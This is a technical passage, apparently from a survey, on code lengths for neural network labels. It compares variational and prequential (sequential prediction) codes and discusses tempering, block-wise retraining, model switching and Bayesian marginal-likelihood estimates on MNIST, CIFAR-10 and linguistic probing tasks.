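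In *Central Limit Theorem for Bayesian Neural Network trained with Variational Inference*, Descours, Huix and colleagues (2024) study training with the factor 1/M for regression networks with one hidden layer whose output is divided by M. Earlier work had shown that this training approaches a limit as M grows, and they calculate how networks of finite width fluctuate around it. Estimating the expected loss by drawing random weights, as people do in practice, gives the same fluctuations as calculating it exactly. A method that draws only two random vectors per step needs less computation but fluctuates more, and it was still more efficient overall in their experiments. It is not yet known whether training reaches the best q.

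Zhang and Randrianarisoa ask whether tempering can restore the exact posterior's predictions when the output is divided by √M. For their linear network, they let T shrink as a power of M. The table gives the limiting predictions at one test input in their simulation with 40 examples and two inputs. They chose the constant in T to match the exact mean in the 1/√M row and the exact variance in the 1/M row.

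| Factor on the KL term | Mean prediction | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no tempering) | 0 | 0.50 |
| Proportional to 1/√M | 1.03 | 0.50 |
| Proportional to 1/M^(3/4) | 2.05 | 0.50 |
| Proportional to 1/M | 2.05 | 0.25 |
| Proportional to 1/M^(5/4) | 2.05 | 0 |
| Exact posterior, no tempering | 1.03 | 0.25 |

No factor of this form gives both the right mean and the right variance. By the time the variance starts to fall, the mean has already reached the least-squares prediction of 2.05, as if there were no prior. The result covers only linear networks with one hidden layer. In these networks, tempering doesn't correct the errors caused by the independent family, because it replaces predictions that ignore the data with ones that are overconfident or fit the data too closely.

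Tempering also means that the training objective is no longer a code length for the original model. The objective is

T · KL(q ‖ w) + E_q[−log₂ p_θ(D)],

which counts only a fraction T of the bits for the weights. Suppose a network has memorised random CIFAR-10 labels, its weights take 200 kbits, and the labels then take almost none. With T = 0.1, the objective is about 20 kbits, although no code can send those labels in noticeably fewer than 166.

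Dividing the objective by T restores the full KL term but multiplies the log loss by 1/T. For classification, this gives a valid but wasteful code. With T = ½, the code assigns probabilities of 0.81 and 0.01 to two labels whose model probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, leaving 18% of the total probability unused. For regression with Gaussian noise, Zhang and Randrianarisoa show that tempering gives the exact posterior of a different model, with noise variance Tσ² instead of σ². That model has its own proper code length.

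Alice can still use a q that she trained with tempering, as long as she counts the full KL term afterwards. This gives a valid code length for the original model, though usually not the shortest the family allows. Hinton and van Camp's final objective was a code length because they had raised their factor to 1 by then.

### Variational training of large networks

Despite these results, variational training can work well in large networks. Shen and colleagues found that their IVON optimiser gave GPT-2 a lower perplexity than AdamW, a variant of Adam. They also trained ResNets, a standard family of image classifiers, from scratch, and report that IVON consistently matched or outperformed Adam on both kinds of network and estimated uncertainty better. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (2025) adds that on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, variational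 learning substantially reduced the overfitting common with AdamW.

All of these results measure prediction, and none includes the bits for the weights. At 0.53 bits per weight, as in Graves's phoneme network, the 773 million weights of the GPT-2 model would take 410 Mbits. That is enough to encode about 112 million tokens, the word fragments that the model predicts, at a perplexity of 12.6. The code for the weights could be short compared with a much larger training text, but confirming this would require calculating the full KL term.

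The good predictions are compatible with the theorems about wide networks, which describe the q with the shortest code as the width grows and the data stay fixed. Large language models, by contrast, train on a lot of text, and training may stop far from the shortest code. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* argues that theories about poor Gaussian approximations overlook the effect of the learning algorithm. Ordinary gradient descent with a fixed step size tends towards settings where the loss curves gently in every direction. In the paper's experiments, which include ResNets and vision transformers, variational learning leads to even flatter settings. If that accounts for the good predictions, they depend partly on how the optimiser moves through the space of weights, which the code length doesn't measure.

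## The prequential code: encoding each label from what came before

In a variational code, Alice uses part of her message to send the weights. She can avoid sending them if Bob trains the network himself. He starts with no labels, but he receives them one after another and can train on the ones he has. If Alice trains in the same way on the same labels, they always have the same network, and she can use it to encode the next label. This is a prequential code, and its length is the sum of the network's log losses on the labels, each measured before the network trains on that label.

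The name "prequential" combines "predictive" and "sequential". Dawid (1984) introduced it in *Present Position and Potential Developments*. In the same year, Rissanen (1984) connected universal codes with prediction in *Universal Coding, Information, Prediction, and Estimation*. Grünwald and Kotłowski (2010) point out in *Prequential Plug-In Codes that Achieve Optimal Redundancy Rates* that Dawid proposed a way of forecasting rather than a code. The two are mathematically the same because the log loss of a forecast is the length of a codeword.

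Like cross-validation, prequential scoring never uses a label to predict itself. But cross-validation can use the third label to predict the seventh and the seventh to predict the third. The tutorial *Prequential Analysis* treats this as an indirect source of over-optimism, which prequential scoring avoids by using only earlier labels to predict each one.

### Bayesian predictions

Suppose Alice predicts each label by averaging over the posterior from the earlier labels. Leaving the images out of the notation, her prediction for label i is

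p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) = ∫ p_θ(yᵢ) p(θ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) dθ.

Bayes' rule gives the posterior as w(θ) p_θ(y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) / p(y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁). Putting this into the integral turns the prediction into a ratio of two marginal likelihoods:

p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) = p(y₁, …, yᵢ) / p(y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁).

When Alice multiplies her n predictions, each numerator cancels the next denominator, and only p(y₁, …, yₙ) remains. Her log losses therefore add up to exactly the Bayesian code length. The order of the labels doesn't affect the total, because the marginal likelihood averages a product over θ, and the factors can be multiplied in any order.

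Suppose Alice encodes the ten coin flips with Laplace's rule, the smoothed rule introduced earlier. Reordering the flips can change the individual losses but not their sum. If her eight heads come first, they take 3.17 bits and the two tails take 5.78, for a total of 8.95 bits. If the tails come first, they take 1.58 bits and the heads take 7.37, which gives the same total.

Conversely, Grünwald and Roos stress that every strategy for predicting the next item defines a probability distribution over whole sequences. The predicted probabilities add up to one at each step, so their products over all possible sequences also add up to one, which satisfies Kraft's inequality. Alice can therefore build a valid code from any prediction method, even one with no prior or posterior.

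### Plug-in predictions

Nobody can average over the exact posterior of a large network, so people train one network and predict with it. A code that predicts each item with a single parameter estimate is called a plug-in code. It generally differs from the Bayesian code, and its length depends on the order of the data.

Suppose Alice wants to send the numbers 0, 0 and 3, which she models with a bell curve of variance 1 and unknown mean. Her prior for the mean is a bell curve with centre 0 and variance 1. After i numbers, the plug-in and Bayesian codes both centre their next prediction on the sum so far divided by i + 1. The plug-in code keeps the variance at 1, while the Bayesian code raises it to 1 + 1/(i + 1) because the mean is still uncertain. The lengths below omit a constant that is the same in every case.

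| Order | Plug-in code (bits) | Bayesian code (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 3 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| 3, 0, 0 | 8.8 | 5.9 |

When the 3 comes first, it moves the next two plug-in predictions away from zero. The Bayesian code makes the same errors, but its predictive distribution is wider, so it encodes them in fewer bits than the plug-in code does.

Plug-in codes also need protection at the start, because predicting coin flips with the raw frequency so far can make the code infinitely long. Grünwald and de Rooij describe two remedies in *Asymptotic Log-loss of Prequential Maximum Likelihood Codes*. Alice can add an imaginary first outcome to the data, or use a fixed code until both heads and tails have appeared. Rissanen regarded the predictive length as an approximation to the stochastic complexity rather than another definition of it, citing this "inherent singularity" and the requirement that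 the data have an order.

For data with no natural order, Rissanen suggested using whichever order gives the shortest code. This works if Bob only wants the collection of numbers. But if each label belongs to a particular image, Alice must also tell Bob which order she chose. Specifying one of the 50,000! orders of the CIFAR-10 labels takes about 708 kbits, over four times the length of the uniform code. She could instead try 1,024 random orders and identify the best one with 10 bits. In practice, researchers usually shuffle the data once and keep that order.

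Some people have tried to bring network predictions closer to the Bayesian ones. He and Lin (2020), in *Continual Learning from the Perspective of Compression*, compared a plug-in code with an approximate Bayesian code that used a variational posterior. They encoded the MNIST images rather than the labels, one digit class at a time, training the network on the earlier classes before it encoded the next. The approximate Bayesian code was much longer at first and only gradually closed the gap. With a prior, it did well only when the prior width was near 0.1, and it was shortest without a prior. The task was unusual because each block contained a digit the network had never seen. Still, the chain-rule identity holds only for the exact posterior, so an approximate one does not guarantee Alice the Bayesian code length.

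### When no member of the class is right

Plug-in codes can learn more slowly if the data come from outside the model class. Bell curves are an example. Suppose the data have variance v, but every bell curve in the class has variance 1. The average of i numbers estimates the true mean with an expected squared error of v/i, so encoding the next number takes an expected v/(2i) nats more than it would with the best bell curve. Over n numbers, this adds up to about (v/2) ln n nats. For n = 1,000, that is about 20 bits if v = 4, compared with about 5 bits if v = 1.

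If Alice widens the bell curve to variance 1 + 1/i, which is nearly what the Bayesian code does, her expected excess is ½ ln(1 + 1/i) nats for any v, because the wider curve exactly offsets the larger errors. The total is about ½ ln n nats.

Grünwald and Kotłowski prove that this problem affects essentially every plug-in code for the common one-parameter classes. Coins are the exception because the class of all coins already contains every distribution over a single flip. They also prove that modifying the maximum-likelihood prediction so that it falls slightly outside the class, like the wider bell curve, restores the usual ½ ln n. The modified prediction is generally as easy to compute as the original.

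The distortion can go in either direction. Grünwald and de Rooij give the example of predicting counts with Poisson distributions when every count is 4. After the first count, the plug-in estimate is right and never changes, so Alice uses no more bits on learning. Using fewer bits can still hurt comparisons between model classes, because the class that contains the true distribution needs the usual number of extra bits for learning, while the number for the other class depends on the true distribution's variance. When Grünwald and de Rooij chose between Poisson and geometric distributions, the error rate fell more slowly with plug-in codes than with other universal codes.

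These theorems give no figure for a network with millions of weights, but they suggest that Alice could save bits by averaging the predictions of several trained networks, because the average can differ from the predictions of every network in the class.

### Encoding the labels in blocks

Training a new network after every label would take far too much computation. Blier and Ollivier therefore retrain only at certain points and encode all the labels in between with the same network:

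1. Alice and Bob agree on an architecture, a training procedure, a random seed and the sizes of the blocks.
2. Alice sends the first block of labels with the uniform code.
3. Both of them train a network from scratch on all the labels sent so far. With the same seed, they get the same weights.
4. Alice encodes the next block with this network, and Bob decodes it.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until Alice has sent every label.

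Suppose there are 10,000 labels in ten classes, and Alice retrains after 100 and after 1,000 of them.

| Labels | Network trained on | Bits per label | Bits for the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing (uniform code) | 3.32 | 332 |
| 101–1,000 | 100 labels | 1.2 | 1,080 |
| 1,001–10,000 | 1,000 labels | 0.4 | 3,600 |
| Total | | | 5,012 |

The uniform code would take 33,219 bits. Most of the bits in Alice's message encode the last block, where she keeps using a network trained on only 1,000 labels. If she also retrained after 3,000 labels and the loss then fell to 0.25 bits per label, the total would drop to 3,962 bits. Any choice of blocks gives a valid code length, but smaller blocks usually give a shorter one.

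For CIFAR-10, Blier and Ollivier trained 13 networks, one after each of 10, 20, 40 and so on up to 40,960 labels. Doubling the intervals keeps the computation down. If every network makes the same number of passes through its data, the 13 together process about 1.6 times as many examples as one network trained on the full set. Retraining after every label would mean processing about 25,000 times as many examples as that one network.

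Because Alice sends no weights, the size of the network has no direct effect on the code length. Even a network with a hundred million weights gives a short code if it predicts well after 1,000 labels. Bob must reproduce Alice's training exactly, including the random choices, or he will decode the next block with the wrong probabilities. Researchers who only want the code length can train each network once and add up its losses on the next block.

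### The learning algorithm in place of a prior

In a Bayesian code, the prior determines what Alice predicts when she has few labels. In a prequential code for networks, the whole learning procedure determines this, including the architecture, initial weight distribution, optimiser, stopping rule and any regularisation. Changing any of these changes the code, even if the set of functions the network could represent stays the same.

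Blier and Ollivier tested this with a 13-layer VGG network, a standard design for classifying images. They trained it once without data augmentation or batch normalisation and once with both. Augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, such as mirror images, with their labels unchanged. Batch normalisation rescales the values inside the network during training. The two versions gave clearly different code lengths, and the shorter was the shortest of any single network they tried on CIFAR-10.

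Augmentation uses an expectation about the labels that most people would find hard to write as a prior over weights. If Alice and Bob agree that a mirrored photograph of a horse still shows a horse, each label gives them information about two images. This agreement adds nothing to the code length, because it doesn't depend on the labels Alice is about to send.

If Alice chooses anything after looking at the labels, she has to tell Bob what she chose, which usually takes few bits. Naming the best of 250 combinations of learning rate, batch size and other settings takes 8 bits, which is negligible next to a code length of tens of thousands of bits. A more serious problem would arise if the network had already trained on some of the same labels for another purpose. Its code could then be very short even if the learning algorithm had learned nothing from Alice's message.

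### Catching up after a bad start

Large networks often predict badly after training on very few examples. They fit those examples perfectly and then make confident mistakes on the next ones, and encoding the correct label after such a mistake can take more bits than the uniform code would.

In Blier and Ollivier's experiment on CIFAR-10, the better-trained VGG network needed fewer bits per label than the uniform code after about 1,000 labels. Its total code length stayed above the uniform code's until about 5,000 labels because of the extra bits it had used on the first ones. A network with a single hidden layer of 5,000 units did worse than the uniform code for the first 10,000 labels, so poor compression of early labels is not limited to deep networks.

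*Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2008) calls this the catch-up phenomenon and illustrates it with the text of *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. One model predicts each character from the previous one, and a second uses the previous two. The second has more probabilities to learn, so the first predicts better for about 100,000 characters, by which point its total code length is about 40,000 bits shorter. The second model predicts better after that, but its total doesn't match the first's until about 310,000 characters.

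Bayesian averaging of the two models doesn't solve this. With equal prior weights, its code length is at most one bit longer than the better of the two totals. But it weights each model by how well it has predicted all the characters so far, so it follows the first model until 310,000 characters, even though the second has predicted better for most of that time.

To fix this, van Erven and colleagues put the prior on sequences of models instead of single models. One such sequence uses the first model for 100,000 characters and the second from then on. The second model still learns from all the earlier text, so it is already trained when the switch happens. If a switch after i characters has prior probability 1/(i(i + 1)), specifying this switch takes 33 bits, and switching saves about 40,000 bits compared with using the second model throughout. Van Erven and colleagues average over all the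 sequences, which gives a code at least as short as specifying any one of them. Their algorithm takes time proportional only to the number of items times the number of models.

*Learning with Random Learning Rates* (2018) uses the same method to combine neural classifiers. Its prior on switching times is also 1/(t(t + 1)), and it treats all the classifiers as equally likely. With four classifiers, a switch after 1,000 labels would take about 22 bits to encode, plus a few bits for the number of switches.

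Blier and Ollivier used a simpler version, in which Alice names the best model for each block from among the uniform code, a small convolutional network and the two versions of the VGG network. Naming one of four models for each of 13 blocks takes at most 26 bits. Choosing a model per block saved about 11 kbits on CIFAR-10 but made almost no difference on MNIST.

In a further test, Alice had only one architecture but could stop training after any number of passes through the data, up to ten. The resulting code was only 300 bits longer than the one that switched between four models. Much of the excess code length for the early labels therefore seems to come from training too long on too few labels, which Alice can avoid without a smaller network.

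### Learning continuously

Training from scratch for each block also discards everything the previous network had learned. Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, tried training one network continuously instead. For each new batch of examples, their procedure has these steps:

1. Record the log loss on the batch and add it to the code length.
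2. Adjust the network's confidence, using the batch.
3. Train the weights on the batch.
4. Train them further on some earlier examples.

Bob can carry out steps 2 to 4 as soon as he has decoded the batch, so this is a prequential code with very small blocks.

Without the last step, the network would train on each example only once and learn too little from it. Keeping earlier examples in memory and sampling them at random is a common solution, but a large data set may not fit in memory, and reading random items from a disk is slow. Bornschein and colleagues instead use replay streams, each of which tracks a position in the stored data. At each step, a stream supplies one example and moves forward one place, occasionally jumping back to the beginning.

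If a stream jumps back to the first example with probability 1/t when t examples have arrived, every earlier example is equally likely to come up. Suppose the bookmark is equally likely to be at any of places 1 to t − 1. Moving it forward makes places 2 to t equally likely, and a jump with probability 1/t then gives place 1 the same probability as the others. With several dozen streams, the computer gets nearly random examples while only reading forwards.

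For shuffled data, this even replay gave the shortest codes. But for 37 million photographs in date order, where the task was to predict the place each one showed, Bornschein and colleagues got much shorter codes by replaying recent photographs more often. Prequential codes suit such data well because the order is part of what the network has to learn.

Step 2 is their forward calibration. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores to probabilities, and multiplying all the scores by a positive number below one makes it less confident. Suppose a network choosing between two classes always gives the class it predicts probability 0.98 but is wrong one time in ten. Encoding the labels then takes 0.59 bits per label on average. Halving the scores lowers that probability to 0.88 and the average to 0.47 bits, although the network makes the same number of mistakes. The network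 is usually overconfident because it has already fitted the labels it trained on, so only new labels show how confident it should be. Forward calibration therefore adjusts the multiplier on each new batch, after recording the batch's loss and before training the network on it. In their block-wise runs, they had to set aside 10% of the earlier labels for calibration instead.

They also predict with a running average of the weights. After each training step, the average moves a small part of the way towards the current weights, while training continues from the current weights. Averaging smooths out some of the random variation between steps.

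Bornschein and colleagues measured the effect of three techniques, separately and together. Label smoothing trains the network to assign each label a probability slightly below 1. Weight standardisation rescales the weights in each convolutional filter to a common mean and spread. All the runs used averaged weights, so the comparison doesn't show how much averaging contributed. The table gives code lengths in thousands of nats.

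| Data and network | None | Forward calibration | Label smoothing | Weight standardisation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 32.4 | 31.8 | 32.1 | 26.4 | 23.3 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG | 103.4 | 100.7 | 102.8 | 93.1 | 89.1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2,330 | 2,270 | 2,280 | – | 2,210 |

On CIFAR-10, the three techniques together shortened the code by 28%, from 46.7 to 33.6 kbits. Weight standardisation accounted for most of the reduction. It helped VGG networks much more here than in ordinary training, but the results for ResNets were inconclusive. A code length for "a VGG network on CIFAR-10" is therefore hard to interpret without the training details.

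Continuous training can suffer from the warm-start problem. A network trained on some of the data and then on all of it often predicts worse than one trained on all of it from scratch, even if the earlier and later data come from the same source. Bornschein and colleagues compared the methods over a wide range of computing budgets, and continuous training usually gave the shortest code. The exception was CIFAR-100 with very large budgets, where training from scratch for each block gave a shorter code. They suspect the warm-start problem caused this, because the continuously trained networks also had lower test accuracy at the end.

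In a separate comparison with ordinary training, the VGG network selected for its short code had a higher test error on CIFAR-100 (32.0% against 28.1%) but a lower one on CIFAR-10 (5.8% against 6.9%). Uneven replay may contribute to the higher error on CIFAR-100. With 50 streams and 50,000 examples, the 500th example comes up about 230 times by the end and the 25,000th only about 35 times. Ordinary training also commonly lowers the learning rate towards the end, and Bornschein and colleagues note that it isn't obvious how to do this when new data keep arriving.

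### One pass through a text

Language models often train on each piece of text only once. The software computes the loss on each batch before it updates the weights on that batch, so each recorded loss measures how well the model predicts text it has not yet trained on. Any sequential predictor defines a code, so the sum of these losses over the run, which is the area under the training curve, is a prequential code length for the training text.

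Suppose a model trains on 10 billion tokens with an average loss of 3.2 nats per token over the run. The code length is 46 gigabits, or 5.8 gigabytes, compared with 40 gigabytes for the text itself at four bytes per token. The calculation uses the average loss over the run, not the lower loss at the end, because Bob has to decode the early text with the early model.

The sum must contain only the log loss, so Alice would have to leave out weight penalties and label smoothing, which change the number that the software minimises. The sum must also include only losses from the first pass. On a second pass, the losses are lower because the model has already trained on the text, which Bob would already have.

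## The two code lengths compared on the same data

Both codes can send the same labels, so we can compare their lengths directly. Blier and Ollivier measured both on the training labels of MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each code, they report the network that gave the shortest length, along with its test accuracy. In the last row, Alice switches to the best network for each block.

| Code | MNIST (kbits) | Test accuracy | CIFAR-10 (kbits) | Test accuracy |
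|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Variational | 24.1 | 95.5% | 89.0 | 61.6% |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |
| Prequential with switching | 4.05 | 99.5% | 34.6 | 93.3% |

The variational code needed about six times as many bits as the plain prequential code on MNIST and about twice as many on CIFAR-10. Blier and Ollivier did not expect this, because variational training minimises the variational length directly, while ordinary training only minimises the loss on labels that Bob already has.

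The paper gives two sets of variational figures. Those above come from its text and an appendix table, while the main results table gives 22.2 kbits and 98.2% accuracy for MNIST, and 66.5% accuracy for CIFAR-10 with the same 89.0 kbits. The prequential code is much shorter in both sets of figures. But the MNIST error rate is 4.5% in one set and 1.8% in the other, so the accuracies are too inconsistent for a precise comparison.

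Bornschein and colleagues later found shorter prequential codes by training one network continuously. Their best lengths were 2,100 nats (3.0 kbits) for MNIST and 22,100 nats (31.9 kbits) for CIFAR-10. They compare the CIFAR-10 result with Blier and Ollivier's 45.3 kbits. It is 30% shorter than that, but only 8% shorter than the 34.6 kbits Blier and Ollivier reached with switching. The ImageNet labels took 1.93 million nats (2.8 Mbits) to encode with a manually tuned ResNet-50, compared with 3.32 million (4.8 Mbits) in an earlier study led by Bornschein.

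### Random labels

Blier and Ollivier also tested the variational code on labels that contain no pattern. They used a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 200 units, which can fit random MNIST labels under ordinary training. They trained it to minimise the variational length, once with the real labels and once with random ones. With the real labels, the length fell below that of the uniform code, and about half of the bits encoded the weights. With random labels, the length settled at the uniform code's 199 kbits, and the KL term fell to almost zero.

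This result is correct because no code can shorten random labels by more than a few bits. Storing a label in the weights takes at least as many bits as it saves, so Alice gets the shortest code by leaving the weights at the prior and guessing the labels.

Blier and Ollivier ran this test only for the variational code. To estimate how a prequential code would do, suppose that a network trained on the random labels so far gives probability 0.9 to one class for each new image and divides the rest equally among the other nine. It is right one time in ten, so a label takes 5.9 bits on average, compared with 3.3 under the uniform code. All 60,000 labels would take about 350 kbits. The prequential length would therefore greatly overstate the information in the labels unless Alice stopped training early or switched to the uniform code. The variational length was accurate without either safeguard.

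### Differences between the runs

The variational and prequential results on real labels come from very different networks. The variational runs used either a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 256 units or a network like LeNet, an early convolutional design. The LeNet-like network had two convolutional layers, with 6 and 16 filters, and three fully connected layers, for a total of about 62,000 weights on CIFAR-10. Blier and Ollivier report in the main text that LeNet-like networks gave the shortest variational codes, but they write in the appendix that fully connected ones compressed better. All these runs used a Gaussian approximate posterior with independent weights.

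The best network for the prequential code on MNIST had eight convolutional layers with up to 256 filters each. The best on CIFAR-10 was the 13-layer VGG network, which has roughly 15 million weights and was trained with batch normalisation and data augmentation. Both networks used dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting. Blier and Ollivier also tried a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 256 units for the prequential code on MNIST. Its code length would have allowed a closer comparison, but they published only the code length for the best network.

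The variational networks were small partly because Blier and Ollivier tried several architectures and small ones gave the shortest variational codes. Even so, the comparison mixes the effect of the code with the effects of architecture and training.

The accuracies also exaggerate the difference. Blier and Ollivier classified test images using a single set of weights drawn from the variational network's approximate posterior. They point out that other researchers got better MNIST accuracy by using the mean weights instead. This choice doesn't affect the code length, which averages the log loss over weights drawn from the approximate posterior.

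The depth of the networks can't explain most of the gap on MNIST, although Bornschein and colleagues, whose results show this, also used a more elaborate training procedure. They computed a prequential length of 4,400 nats, or 6.3 kbits, for a LeNet with 99.0% test accuracy. That length is about a quarter of Blier and Ollivier's variational length. A deeper network reduced it by only another 3.3 kbits, to 3.0 kbits. They give no such figure for CIFAR-10.

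Some conclusions don't require the two codes to use the same network. Any valid code gives an upper bound on the number of bits the labels need, so the VGG result proves that a network with millions of weights can compress the CIFAR-10 labels to 45.3 kbits or less. The variational length of 89.0 kbits is therefore a loose bound on how far those labels can be compressed. But this doesn't show that an exact Bayesian code would be long for either the VGG network or the small networks. There is no variational length for the VGG network, and those for the small networks are only upper bounds on the Bayesian lengths.

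### Estimates of the exact Bayesian length

Blier and Ollivier suggested that the variational code might be longer than the prequential code because of poor optimisation, a poor approximating family or a Bayesian code that is itself long. They linked a long Bayesian code to the catch-up phenomenon and to a common complaint that Bayesian model selection is too conservative. They doubted that the prior mattered much, partly because ordinary training also uses Gaussian starting weights and weight decay. That argument is weak because weight decay only affects where the trained weights end up, while the Bayesian code length also depends on how much of the prior's probability falls on weights that predict well. A prior that is harmless in ordinary training can therefore still give a long code.

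An estimate of the exact length would help choose between these explanations. The simplest method is to draw many networks from the prior and average the probabilities they give to the labels. If the exact length were 45 kbits, that average would be 2^(−45,000) and could come almost entirely from networks too rare to appear in any feasible sample. Lotfi and colleagues describe refinements that move gradually from the prior to the posterior, but they wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet made sampling work for networks with millions of weights.

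Sampling is feasible on a much smaller scale. Baldock and Marzari (2019), in *Bayesian Neural Networks at Finite Temperature*, estimated the marginal likelihood of two networks on 500 MNIST labels. They fitted a Gaussian around the trained weights of each network, because they could calculate the volume under it exactly. They then sampled from 100 distributions between the Gaussian and the true posterior, and added up the changes in log volume along the way.

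The network with one hidden layer had about 10,700 weights and a Bayesian code length of about 153 nats, or 0.2 kbits. The network with three hidden layers had about 14,000 weights and a Bayesian code length of about 2,485 nats, or 3.6 kbits. The uniform code takes 1,151 nats, or 1.7 kbits. Both networks could fit all 500 labels perfectly, but the Bayesian code for the deeper one was more than twice as long as the uniform code.

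The main reason is probably the prior, which was uniform and 50 times as wide as the usual range of starting weights. Baldock and Marzari note that a different prior or more data might reverse the ranking of the two networks. Their method also counts only the weights around one solution, which can overestimate the code length. Reordering the hidden units gives equivalent solutions elsewhere, but counting them all would save at most 331 nats, so the deeper network's code would still be far longer than the uniform code.

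The short length for the shallow network is less certain. It is the difference between 19,946 nats, which follows from the prior, and 19,793 nats, which is a sampling estimate. A 1% error in that estimate would be about 198 nats, which is more than the 153-nat difference.

For larger networks, researchers have turned to the Laplace approximation, with its single bell curve around the trained weights. Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, made this practical for ResNets by simplifying the calculation of the loss's curvature. One version keeps some of the correlations between weights in the same layer, and another treats all weights as independent. During training, they also adjusted the prior width of each layer to raise the estimated marginal likelihood. Multiplying their averages per label by the number of labels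 gives these lengths:

| Labels and network | With correlations (kbits) | Independent weights (kbits) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 13.7 | 47.9 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 5.5 | 11.6 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 69.8 | 98.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 51.7 | 63.2 |

The shortest estimates, 5.5 and 51.7 kbits, are close to Blier and Ollivier's plain prequential lengths and far below their variational ones. If these estimates are roughly right, an exact Bayesian code with well-chosen prior widths need not be much longer than a prequential code. The estimates with independent weights are longer in every row, which fits the explanation that Blier and Ollivier's approximating family was too simple. However, the independent-weight version also measures curvature differently and led to different trained networks.

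Unlike a variational length, a Laplace estimate is not an upper bound, so it can be too short. The ResNet estimate of 0.717 nats per label looks too short. It should equal the average loss of Bayesian predictions over the whole sequence, including early predictions based on very few labels. But the trained ResNet's test loss was still 0.595 nats after all 50,000 labels. In Bornschein and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 run, the average over the sequence was 0.44 nats and the final test loss was 0.24, a much larger drop. Bayesian averaging may predict better than the single trained ResNet, but it would have to be much better for the estimate to be right.

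The estimate also leaves out the bits needed to encode the tuned prior. Immer and colleagues tuned up to about 400 quantities for a ResNet, which would add 3 to 13 kbits at 8 to 32 bits each. When they used data augmentation, they multiplied the log-likelihood by five, so the result is no longer a code length for the original labels. A prequential code can use augmentation without this change.

Infinitely wide networks are easier to analyse. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017) explains that the outputs of such a network follow a Gaussian process if its weights are random and independent, which makes exact Bayesian inference possible for regression. For class labels, *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) uses the same limit to approximate the marginal likelihood. In a check on ten MNIST images, random finite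 networks produced each labelling about as often as the Gaussian process did. Direct sampling doesn't work for 60,000 labels, so this check can't establish how accurate the approximation is for a full training set.

*A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (2020) connects the infinite-width limit with prequential coding. An infinitely wide network that starts from random weights and is trained fully on the items so far is a random draw from the exact posterior. Coding each next item with such a draw gives a total log loss that is, on average, at least the Bayesian length. For example, suppose two equally likely draws give the next label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Using one of them at random takes 1.74 bits on average, while the Bayesian prediction averages the probabilities to 0.5 and takes one bit.

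In this limit, a prequential code that uses one trained network at a time can't be shorter on average than the exact Bayesian code. Real image classifiers have finite width, and their training includes dropout, augmentation and early stopping, so they aren't draws from the posterior of a simple Gaussian prior. Their prequential codes could be shorter than the Bayesian code for the same architecture.

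There is also some evidence that a richer approximating family would have helped. In *Global inducing point variational posteriors for Bayesian neural networks*, Ober and Aitchison (2020) made the weights in each layer depend on the weights drawn for the layers below. Their method passes a small set of learned, artificial inputs through the lower layers, then fits the next layer to learned targets by Bayesian linear regression. It reached 86.7% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 without augmentation or tempering, compared with 61.6% for Blier and Ollivier's shortest variational code. But the priors also differed, and higher accuracy doesn't guarantee a shorter code.

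### Linguistic labels

Voita and Titov found that the two codes had similar lengths on language data. Their classifiers predicted linguistic properties, such as a word's part of speech, from the representations inside ELMo, a language model with three layers. Layer 0 represents each word on its own, while layers 1 and 2 also use the surrounding words. Alice sends the labels to Bob, who has ELMo's representation of every word.

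The main experiment used 950,028 words, each with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For both codes, the classifier started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. As a control, Voita and Titov replaced the real tags with random ones, using the same tag for every occurrence of a word. A classifier can learn these random tags only by memorising each word's tag.

| Layer and tags | Test accuracy | Variational (kbits) | Prequential (kbits) |
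|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, real | 93.7% | 163 | 173 |
| Layer 0, random | 96.3% | 267 | 302 |
| Layer 1, real | 97.5% | 85 | 96 |
| Layer 1, random | 91.9% | 470 | 515 |
| Layer 2, real | 97.3% | 103 | 115 |
| Layer 2, random | 89.4% | 612 | 717 |

A uniform code would take about 5,100 kbits. The variational code was 6% to 15% shorter than the prequential code in every row, and both codes ranked the six cases in the same order. At layer 0 the classifier predicted the random tags more accurately than the real ones, but both codes were much longer for the random tags. Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with ten classifier designs, which had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. The variational code was shorter in every comparison.

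They then computed both codes for the trained ELMo and for a copy whose upper layers had random weights, on seven tasks that included finding names and identifying which words refer to the same thing. For layers 1 and 2 of the trained model, the prequential code was usually shorter, by up to 14%. For the copy with random weights, the variational code was shorter on every task, by up to 19%.

The two codes ranked the trained model's upper layers differently on two of the seven tasks. For names, the variational code length was 27 kbits with layer 1 and 30 with layer 2, while the prequential lengths were 27 and 26. For relations between words, the variational lengths were 8.0 and 8.4 kbits, and the prequential lengths were 8.8 and 8.6. The prequential ranking matched test accuracy on both tasks, but such small differences are weak evidence for either code.

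Voita and Titov suspect that Blier and Ollivier got long variational codes because of the variational method they used. Voita and Titov trained with a prior that removes units. For the real tags at layer 0, this cut the two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 33 and 49, and kept 406 of the 1,024 inputs. Alice then had to describe only about 17,000 of the original 2 million weights.

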